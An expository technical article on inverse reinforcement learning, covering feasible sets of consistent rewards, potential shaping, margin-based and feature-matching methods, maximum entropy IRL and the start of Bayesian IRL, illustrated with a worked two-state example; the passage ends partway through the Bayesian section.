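# Representing the set of reward functions consistent with demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

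## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why one answer is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation, from how the agent acts. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the problem to the study of revealed preferences in economics and psychology, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose. In an early engineering success that Arora and Doshi (2018) recount in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recordings,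 then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

However, many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. More recordings cannot remove this ambiguity, because it remains even when we know exactly what the expert (the usual name for the observed agent) does in every state it visits. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for, and we need a few definitions to make that precise.

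### Decision processes, policies and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state s₀, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the dynamics p(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

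A two-state world from a proof in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) is enough to illustrate these parts. In state 1, action 1 keeps the agent there and action 2 moves it to state 2. State 2 is absorbing, meaning both actions keep the agent there. A reward for this world is a list of four numbers, (r11, r12, r21, r22), where r12 is the reward for action 2 in state 1. Suppose for now that the reward is (0.5, 1, 0.2, 0) and that γ = 0.9.

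The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there on:

V(s; π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s and following π.

A reward of c at every step adds up to c/(1 − γ), here 10c. An agent that always plays action 1 therefore gets a value of 5 in state 1 and a value of 2 in state 2. The Q-function is the value of taking some action once and following the policy afterwards:

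Q(s, a; π) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′; π), summing over next states s′.

Action 2 in state 1 gives an immediate reward of 1, twice the reward for staying, but it leaves the agent stuck in state 2, so its Q-value is only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, here 2.8 − 5 = −2.2. For action 2 in state 2, the advantage is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. A policy is optimal in every state exactly when no action has a positive advantage over it, so "always action 1" is optimal. An optimal policy always exists, and there may be several. All optimal policies share one value function V⋆ and one Q-function Q⋆, which are the only solution of the Bellman optimality equations V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a) and Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V⋆(s′).

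The same value can be computed in another way, through the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair of state and action:

d(s, a; π) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

An agent that starts in state 1, goes to state 2 and plays action 1 there puts a weight of 0.1 on the pair (state 1, action 2) and 0.9 on the pair (state 2, action 1). Multiplying each weight by the reward for that pair, summing the results and dividing by 1 − γ gives (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2)/0.1 = 2.8, as before. (Skalse and Abate leave out the factor 1 − γ, so in their notation the value is the dot product of the weight and reward vectors.) The dynamics and the policy affect the value only through the occupancy measure, and for a fixed policy the value is linear in the reward.

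The regret of a policy π is V⋆(s₀) − V(s₀; π), the return an agent loses by following π instead of the best policy. In the example, going to state 2 has a regret of 5 − 2.8 = 2.2. Regret is defined for a particular reward, and in inverse reinforcement learning the relevant one is the expert's.

Arora and Doshi explain why distance from the true reward is a poor way to score a learned one. Doubling every entry of a reward changes the numbers but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Two rewards that differ in only a few entries can also produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is no better, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task. Measuring the loss in value avoids both problems, but computing it exactly requires the true reward, which researchers have only in test problems.

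### Why learn a reward and not a copy of the policy

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to imitate the expert than inferring a reward. It trains a policy on the recorded state-action pairs, without a reward. As long as the learner acts in the source environment, the one where the expert acted, it is not obvious what a reward would add.

Learning a reward is more useful than learning a policy when the dynamics may change, because a policy is suited to particular dynamics. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, who posed the inverse problem in 1998, point out that even a slight change, such as a different amount of noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, and that there is no straightforward way to revise it. With a reward, the learner can plan again from scratch. In this sense, Andrew Ng and Russell held the reward to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable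 definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the same reason but add the qualification that a reward can transfer to unseen dynamics "in principle".

Such changes are ordinary. A robotics laboratory may collect demonstrations in simulation, where they are cheap, and then need the behaviour on a physical machine with different friction or mass. Or the dynamics stay the same and a constraint appears, say a limit on energy use or a region that the robot must not enter. Both cases fit one formula. Write p′ for the dynamics of the target environment, where the learned reward will be used, s₀′ for its starting state, and rE for the expert's reward. The regret of a policy π′ is then

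max over π of V(s₀′; π, p′, rE) − V(s₀′; π′, p′, rE),

and a constraint narrows the policies that one may choose from, for instance to those whose expected cost stays within a budget. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this loss for planning under new dynamics and a corresponding one for planning under constraints.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) give interpretability as another reason to want a reward, because it makes explicit why the expert acts as it does. They also note that people find it uncomfortable to describe their intent and much easier to demonstrate it. In Arora and Doshi's example, a designer might reward a car merging onto a busy motorway for matching the speed of the traffic, then discover that this reward doesn't account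 for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Learning from recorded merges is a way to avoid that kind of trial and error.

### Three models of behaviour

Inferring a reward from actions requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given its reward. This assumption is called the model of behaviour, and most papers use one of three.

The oldest assumption about the expert is that it is optimal, meaning its policy achieves the largest possible value V(s₀; π) under its own reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) uses this assumption. It is simple and strict, since a single mistake by the expert contradicts it.

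The other two allow for mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, which the literature credits to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert takes every action with some probability and prefers those with high optimal Q-values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q⋆(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q⋆(s, b)/β), summing over all actions b.

The number β > 0 sets the amount of noise. As it shrinks towards zero the expert becomes optimal, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. (Some authors multiply by β where this formula divides.)

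In the soft-optimal or entropy-regularised model, which Brian Ziebart developed under the name of maximum causal entropy, the randomness is part of what the expert is after. The expert maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

The second term, averaged over actions, is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The best policy is unique and again has an exponential form, π(a|s) = exp(Qsoft(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Qsoft(s, b)/λ), but with a different Q-function inside it:

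Qsoft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Vsoft(s′), where Vsoft(s) = λ log Σ exp(Qsoft(s, b)/λ).

Skalse and Abate motivate the entropy term with a choice between two train journeys. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection but slower otherwise. A perfect planner might take the second, but a person who knows that they sometimes make mistakes may well prefer the direct route. The entropy term roughly captures that preference.

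The two noisy models have similar definitions and coincide in a world with a single state, but with more states their predictions can differ considerably. Consider the two-state world with the reward (0.5, 1, 0.2, 0) and β = λ = 1. In state 2, both models have the expert play action 1 about 55 per cent of the time, because both actions lead to the same place and their rewards differ by only 0.2. In state 1, an optimal expert always stays, a Boltzmann expert stays 90 per cent of the time, and a soft-optimal expert stays only 65 per cent of the time. The soft-optimal expert leaves more often because it can randomise in state 2 with little loss of reward and collect an entropy bonus of about 0.69 at every step, which is more than the reward of 0.5 for staying in state 1, whereas a Boltzmann expert does not count this bonus when choosing actions.

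Because the three models produce different policies from the same reward, a learner infers different rewards from the same observations depending on which model it assumes. None of the three models describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate point to measurable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

### The feasible set

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the expert's policy under a given model of behaviour, assuming the learner knows that policy exactly in every state the expert visits. For an optimal expert, it contains every reward under which none of the expert's alternatives has a positive advantage. Ng and Russell described this set for optimal behaviour, and Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues later studied it in its own right in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). According to *Reward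 Compatibility* (2025), it has since become the common framework for theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning.

For an optimal expert, the set of consistent rewards is very large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. It also includes every positive multiple of any reward in the set. The noisy models rule out more rewards, because how often the expert takes each action depends on how much better one action is than another. If a Boltzmann expert with β = 1 stays in state 1 nine times out of ten, we can infer that the gap between the two Q-values is about 2.2, whereas an optimal expert's behaviour would show only which is larger. Many rewards still produce the same gap, because Q-values depend on later rewards as well as the immediate one.

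Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity is unproblematic under all three models while the learner remains in the source environment. Ties can still cause trouble when the expert is optimal, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward and a planner given that reward may return any of them. The guarantee does not extend to a target environment, where rewards that agree on the best action under the old dynamics can disagree under the new ones, or "generalize differently", as Lazzati and Metelli put it. Planning with two members of the feasible set can then lead to different actions, even though both fit the demonstrations equally well.

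### Stay or move?

The two-state world is small enough to show the whole problem. We set aside the reward used so far, since a learner would not have it. The source environment has the same dynamics as before. From state 1 the expert can stay or move to state 2, which it cannot leave. The expert is optimal and plays action 1 in both states. The learner observes the expert starting from each state. If the learner only saw the expert start in state 1 and stay there, it would never see a choice in state 2 and could not tell which of r21 and r22 is larger.

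The target environment differs only in that action 2 in state 2 now leads to state 1. Action 1 still keeps the agent in state 2. The learner's agent starts in state 2.

In state 2, the agent must choose whether to stay or move to state 1. If it stays for good, it earns r21 at every step, for a total of r21/(1 − γ). If it moves and then remains in state 1, it earns r22 once and r11 from then on, for a total of r22 + γ r11/(1 − γ). A copy of the expert's policy plays action 1 and stays. But the expert chose action 1 in a world where both actions kept it in state 2, so its choice doesn't show whether state 2 is worth leaving. The expert's behaviour in state 1 seems more informative, because there it could have moved to state 2 and never did. This may be because state 1 is the better place to be, or only because r12, the reward for moving, was too low.

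## The first description of the set of consistent rewards (1998–2000)

Control engineers studied the problem decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions make a given control law optimal. He considered a linear system with a single input, a control law that sets the input as a fixed linear function of the state, and quadratic costs.

The smallest such system has a single number x as its state, and x changes at the rate x + u. Without control, x moves away from zero, and the law u = −kx brings it back whenever k is above 1. Suppose the controller minimises the total of qx² + u² over time, for some q > 0. The best law then has k = 1 + √(1 + q), so an observer who sees k = 3 can conclude that q = 3, leaving only the overall scale of the cost unknown. A law with k = 1.5 also brings x back to zero, but no cost of this form makes it optimal.

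The answer is this sharp only because the class of costs is so narrow. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may also include a product of state and input, every linear law of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost. For example, the cost (u + kx)² only restates the law u = −kx, but it makes that law optimal because it is never negative and is zero whenever the controller follows the law.

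Russell (1998) introduced the learning version of the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In the restatement by Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. From these it must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In 2000, Ng and Russell solved a narrower version, with one environment, known dynamics and an optimal expert.

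### One inequality for every consistent reward

In the simplest case that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* covers, the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. A reward is then a vector R with one entry per state. We can renumber the actions in each state so that the expert always takes action 1. The matrix Pₐ has one row per state, which lists the probabilities of each next state after taking action a there.

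The expert's value in a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever action 1 leads. In matrix form this is V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. The expert is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value in any state, which means R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV in every entry. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the expert takes, so R cancels, and what remains is P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

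(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than 1.

The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values under the expert's policy, and the difference P₁ − Pₐ compares where the expert's action and the alternative lead. Everything except R is known, so we can check whether a reward explains the behaviour without solving a planning problem. With N states and k actions, the condition is a set of N(k − 1) linear inequalities in N unknowns.

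The zero reward satisfies all of them, since both sides are then zero. So does any constant reward. If every state pays c, every state has the value c/(1 − γ), and it makes no difference where an action leads. In the algebra, each row of P₁ and of Pₐ sums to 1, so their difference multiplied by a constant vector is zero. Like the zero reward, a constant reward makes every policy optimal. For the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, the inequalities must be strict. (Fischer attaches uniqueness to the weak inequality, which cannot be right, because the zero reward satisfies it.)

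### The inequalities for "stay or move"

In the two-state example the reward depends on the action as well as the state, so the immediate rewards no longer cancel, but the argument is otherwise the same. Lazzati and Metelli work it out in full. The expert plays action 1 in both states and never leaves the state it is in, so its values are r11/(1 − γ) in state 1 and r21/(1 − γ) in state 2. Deviating once, by playing action 2, gives

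Q(1, 2) = r12 + γ r21/(1 − γ) and Q(2, 2) = r22 + γ r21/(1 − γ).

Neither may exceed the value of the state it starts from. Multiplying the condition for state 1 by 1 − γ, and simplifying the one for state 2, we get

r11 ≥ (1 − γ) r12 + γ r21 and r21 ≥ r22.

With γ = 0.9, the reward for staying in state 1 must be at least 0.1 times the reward for moving plus 0.9 times the reward for staying in state 2. The moving reward has a small weight because the agent collects it only once. The reward (0.5, 1, 0.2, 0) from the previous section satisfies the constraints, since 0.5 is more than 0.1 + 0.18 and 0.2 is more than 0.

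Each inequality cuts the four-dimensional space of rewards in half along a flat boundary through the origin, and the feasible set is the overlap of the two halves that satisfy the inequalities. The set is convex, so any average of two consistent rewards is also consistent. It is also a cone, because multiplying a member by a positive number gives another member, and it is therefore unbounded. The cone doesn't narrow to a point at the origin, because it contains a whole plane of rewards that satisfy both inequalities with equality. Adding any reward in this plane to a member of the set gives another member. The plane contains the constant rewards, including zero, and potential shaping accounts for the rest of it.

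### Potential shaping

Designers sometimes add extra rewards to help a reinforcement learner find its way, a practice called reward shaping. It can go wrong. An agent that earns a bonus for riding a bicycle towards a goal may learn to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again and again. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell identified a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called the potential, and adds

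F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back, so riding in a loop earns nothing extra.

The proof that optimal policies stay optimal takes a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term goes to zero as T grows because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. It also lowers all the Q-values in a state s by Φ(s), so the advantages stay the same. Boltzmann and soft-optimal experts behave as before, because their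 choices depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state.

The converse of the theorem, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* describe in terms of symmetry, is that any bonus other than a potential term will change the optimal policy for some dynamics and some original reward.

A potential can change the rewards a lot. Suppose the reward is again (0.5, 1, 0.2, 0), with γ = 0.9, and state 1 has a potential of 0 and state 2 a potential of 10. The reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 rises by 9, and the reward for each step spent in state 2 falls by 1, so the new reward is (0.5, 10, −0.8, −1). The immediate reward for moving is now twenty times the reward for staying in state 1. But state 2 is now worth −8, so moving still has a Q-value of 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8, and staying still has a Q-value of 5.

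Shaping also gives a second description of the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli use in their proofs. Rearranging the definitions of the Q-function and the advantage gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a), summing over next states s′.

If we know the action an optimal expert takes in every state, we can build a reward consistent with that expert from two sets of numbers. We choose any number V for each state, and a number A for each action in each state, where A is zero for the expert's action and zero or less for the others. Every consistent reward can be built this way, and V and A are its optimal values and advantages.

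The part that contains V is a shaping term with potential −V. In the two-state example, two values can be chosen freely, so the set contains a plane. In general, each state adds one free direction, and the demonstrations provide no information about where the expert's reward lies along it. The shaping term depends on the dynamics p, so a term that leaves the best policy unchanged in the source environment can change it in another.

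### Picking the reward with the widest margin

A description of the set doesn't provide a reward to plan with, and the set always contains the useless zero reward. Ng and Russell therefore proposed to choose the member that separates the expert's action most clearly from the alternatives, and they presented this as a heuristic. In each state, the margin is the Q-value of the expert's action minus that of the next best. Their rule is to maximise

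Σₛ [ Q(s, 1) − maxₐ Q(s, a) ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, with a running over the actions other than 1,

among the consistent rewards whose entries all lie between −Rmax and Rmax. The bound is necessary because doubling a reward doubles its margins, so without a bound there would be no largest one. The penalty, with weight λ ≥ 0, favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that a simpler explanation is a better one. Fischer reports that there is a threshold λ₀ above which the zero reward wins. A value just below the threshold gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

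This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently even when it is large. Auxiliary variables replace the maximum and the absolute values, which are not linear. For each state we add a variable tₛ that is at most Q(s, 1) − Q(s, a) for every alternative a, and a variable uₛ that is at least R(s) and at least −R(s). Maximising Σ tₛ − λ Σ uₛ raises each tₛ to the margin and, when λ is positive, lowers each uₛ to |R(s)|. Every constraint is linear because, for a known policy, the Q-values are linear in the reward.

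The same programme works for rewards that depend on the action. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and entries between −1 and 1, the margins are 10 r11 − r12 − 9 r21 in state 1 and r21 − r22 in state 2. The solution depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty λ | Selected reward (r11, r12, r21, r22) | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (1, −1, −1, −1) | 20 |
| between 1 and 4.5 | (1, 0, −1, −1) | 19 |
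| between 4.5 and 10 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| above 10 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Here λ₀ is 10, and a value just below it gives a simple reward, under which staying in state 1 is good and nothing else matters. Ng and Russell demonstrated their algorithms on simple finite and continuous problems and saw the same simplification in the finite case. The Gradient reproduces two of their plots. One shows a reward function that rewards a single state, and the other shows the estimated reward becoming simpler as λ grows.

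The table also shows a weakness of adding up margins. All four rewards have r21 = r22, so the margin in state 2 is zero, even though the expert chose action 1 there. Lowering r21 widens the margin in state 1 by much more than it narrows the margin in state 2, so the sum is largest when the margin in state 2 is zero. This is harmless in the source environment because both actions in state 2 lead to the same place.

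Ng and Russell adapted the rule to two harder cases. In one, there are too many states to list, so the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), and the learner checks the inequalities only on a finite sample of states. Zero may be the only reward these features can express that explains the expert, so the learner is allowed to violate inequalities. Violating one by a given amount lowers the objective twice as much as satisfying it by that amount raises it.

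In the other case, the learner has only recorded trajectories. It estimates the expert's value for each feature by averaging over the recordings, and starts with a random policy for comparison. It then finds the weights for which the expert's value exceeds that of the comparison policies by the most, computes the best policy for the resulting reward, and adds it to the comparison policies. It repeats these steps until the reward is satisfactory.

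Recent work still has to avoid the zero reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) estimates a feasible set from data and needs a separate step to pick a useful member. This step again uses a linear programme, but it maximises the gap in reward between the expert and a single deliberately poor policy, such as one that chooses actions uniformly at random. In its experiments, a small number of poor trajectories was enough.

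### Maximum margin planning

The best-known extension of the margin idea comes from robotics. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to plan routes across outdoor terrain as a human teacher would. Each training example is a map with the teacher's path drawn on it. Every cell of the map has features such as elevation, slope and vegetation, and the learner looks for a vector of weights w that turns the features into rewards. Write f(y) for the total features along a path y. For each example, the weights must satisfy

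w · f(teacher's path) + ζ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y) for every path y.

The loss L(y) measures how far y departs from the teacher's path, for instance by counting the cells that y visits and the teacher did not. A path with two such cells must score at least 2 less than the teacher's, and one with fifty at least 50 less. Ng and Russell's rule covers one-step deviations and treats them all alike. The slack ζ ≥ 0 allows violations with a penalty, so the teacher need not be perfectly consistent. Subject to these constraints, the method minimises the squared length of w plus the slack penalty. Fixing the margin and minimising the weights replaces the bound Rmax, and zero weights now incur a penalty because the slack has to cover the whole loss.

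The result is a quadratic programme, but Ratliff and colleagues solve it with ordinary planning software. They add the loss to the current reward, which temporarily raises the reward of bad paths, and use a fast planner to find the best path. They then shift the weights towards the features of the teacher's path and away from those of the planner's path, and repeat.

In one test, they trained the planner on a single path in one region of a satellite image and then used it in another region. It followed roads in the new region if the training path had kept to the road, and stayed among trees if the path had kept to the trees. In another test, on laser measurements from a helicopter, they compared maximum margin planning with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step directly. The classifier predicted 70 to 85 per cent of steps correctly, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly.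 A cost map learned from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand also did worse, although the trainer had already seen the costs that maximum margin planning found.

A wide margin is useful for imitation. If the margin in a state is 1, a planner whose Q-values are off by less than 0.5 still picks the expert's action there, whereas under the zero reward it may pick any action. Ratliff and colleagues say they aim only to mimic the teacher's behaviour and are "agnostic" about whether a true reward exists.

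They do plan on maps that the teacher never crossed, and the routes there were often good. But a robot moves from cell to cell in the same way on every map, and the transfer depends on the method's assumption that the same features always deserve the same weights. Their theoretical guarantee also requires a teacher on every map, because it covers a series of n planning problems in which the teacher reveals the correct path after each attempt. If some weights w⋆ achieve the full margin on all of them, and the feature vector in each state has length at most 1, the total loss is at most ‖w⋆‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per problem tends to zero as n grows. This loss counts departures from the teacher's path, so it is undefined in an environment where nobody has demonstrated one.

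In the two-state example, two rewards consistent with the expert's policy favor different actions in the target environment, where action 2 in state 2 leads to state 1. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the agent should move from state 2, because moving is worth 9 and staying is worth 0. The reward (0.9, −1, 1, 0) satisfies both inequalities strictly, so it makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, whereas under (1, 0, 0, 0) other policies are also optimal. Under (0.9, −1, 1, 0), state 2 is the better state, and the expert stays out of it only because the penalty for moving there is too large. Staying in state 2 is then worth 10 in the target environment and moving is worth 8.1, so an agent that moves has a regret of 1.9.

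The margins add up to 10 for one reward and 2 for the other, so the rule selects (1, 0, 0, 0). But these margins measure how much the expert would lose by deviating under the old dynamics, and the expert behaves the same way whether it would lose a little or a lot. The demonstrations therefore don't make the reward with the larger margin more likely to be the true one.

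## Choosing one reward, averaging over many, or avoiding the choice (2004–2020)

If demonstrations cannot identify the true reward, a learner can still try to do well whatever that reward is. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights set how much each feature matters. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but they say they could not write down the weights for driving well.

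### Matching the expert's feature counts

Their method compares policies by their feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature along the way:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same counts have the same value under every choice of weights. Policies with nearly the same counts have nearly the same value. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and the learner finds a policy whose counts lie within a distance ε of the expert's counts μE. Then

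|V(π) − V(πE)| = |w · (μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The learner never needs to know w, and the expert need not be optimal.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng use nearly the same loop that Ng and Russell used for recorded trajectories, but they limit the weights to length at most 1. They stop when no such weights give the expert a score more than ε above that of every policy found so far. Some random mixture of those policies then has counts within ε of the expert's. The weights from the last round serve only to guide the search and may be far from the true ones.

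With k features, the number of rounds grows roughly as k log k. The expert's counts must come from recordings. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if there are 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) recordings, which is about 100,000 for 64 features, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return.

The guarantee holds only in the source environment, for two reasons. The new dynamics may make the expert's counts impossible to reproduce. Even if the learner can reproduce them, it earns only what the expert earned under the old dynamics, which may be far less than the new ones allow. The two-state example illustrates the second reason when each state-action pair has its own feature. An expert that starts in state 2 plays action 1 there forever. In the target environment, the learner can match these counts by staying in state 2, and earns 10 r21, as the expert did.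 Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), both earn 0. That was the most the expert could earn, because it could not leave state 2, but the learner could have earned 9 by moving.

### A game against the least favourable reward

Matching also ties the learner to a bad expert. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They proposed a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the weights:

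v⋆ = max over π of min over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μE ].

Here π may be a random mixture of policies, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Because no weight can be negative, the designer must already know whether a higher or lower value of each feature is better.

The learner can always guarantee a value of at least 0. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first, so we can assume the adversary chooses its weights first. The learner can then respond with an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert's. If some policy has higher counts than the expert on every feature, v⋆ is positive and the learner beats the expert under every reward the adversary could have picked.

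Syed and Schapire solve the game in rounds. In each round, the learner plans with the current weights, and the algorithm then shifts weight from features on which the learner does better than the expert to those on which it does worse. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows only with log k.

They tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior, with 2.23 collisions per second, while the game method drove at medium speed without collisions.

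This improvement depends on knowing the signs of the features. A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad has to include both the feature and its negative. The adversary can then penalize any departure from the expert's feature counts, so v⋆ falls to zero and the method goes back to copying the expert. The adversary may also choose weights under which the expert performs terribly, so the method uses the expert's behaviour as a standard of comparison, not as evidence about the reward. Restricting the adversary to the feasible set gives a different criterion, which researchers took up only in 2025.

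### What maximum entropy settles

Many policies and mixtures of policies can share the same feature counts, and neither method above gives a reason to prefer one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the distribution over paths with the largest entropy among those that match the counts. Any other choice would favour some paths in ways the counts do not justify.

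For deterministic dynamics, the calculation is short. Write f(ζ) for the feature counts of a path ζ and P(ζ) for its probability. We maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) equalling the demonstrated counts and the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier θⱼ for each count, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) + θ · f(ζ) + constant = 0, and so

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

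where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

Finding θ means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, and any local maximum is also a global one. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the demonstrated counts minus the counts the model predicts, so at the maximum the two are equal and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

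The Boltzmann model distributes probability differently because it compares actions rather than whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which start on the same road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In the Boltzmann model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

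They tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations. The maximum entropy model's predictions covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the drivers drove. The Boltzmann model reached 77.3 per cent, maximum margin planning 75.3, and a simple rule that picks the fastest route 72.4.

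The 2008 method handles random dynamics only approximately. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced the entropy of whole paths with the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far, because an agent cannot base a decision on random outcomes that have not happened yet. This yields the soft-optimal model and its recursion for Qsoft and Vsoft. They also proved that this model has the smallest worst-case log-loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happens) of any predictor over the behaviours that match the demonstrated counts.

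That theorem is about predicting actions under known dynamics, and it doesn't identify the reward. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the rewards (0.5, 1, 0.2, 0) and (0.5, −3.5, 0.7, 0.5) differ by potential shaping, with a potential of −5 in state 2. A soft-optimal expert behaves identically under both, so the likelihood of its demonstrations is the same. But the two rewards favor different actions in state 2 of the target environment. Under the original reward, staying in state 2 is worth 2, while moving and then remaining in state 1 is worth 4.5. Under the shaped reward, staying is worth 7 and moving is worth 5.

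When the features allow such alternatives, the reward returned depends on the optimiser's starting point or on a penalty on large weights. Ziebart and colleagues advise reading the fitted utilities as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". Lazzati and Metelli class planning with an arbitrary consistent reward as a "best-case" method, because it is sure to generalise well only if that reward is the true one.

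### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir kept all the rewards and gave each a probability. Their method starts from a prior P(R), which describes how plausible each reward is before any demonstration. A uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax represents having no information about the reward. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero suits worlds in which most states have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits tasks with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they used the Ising model from physics as a prior to capture the assumption that similar situations tend to have related rewards.

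The likelihood is the Boltzmann model applied to each observed action. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the probability of a reward given the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ [ exp(Q⋆(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q⋆(sᵢ, b; R)/β) ].

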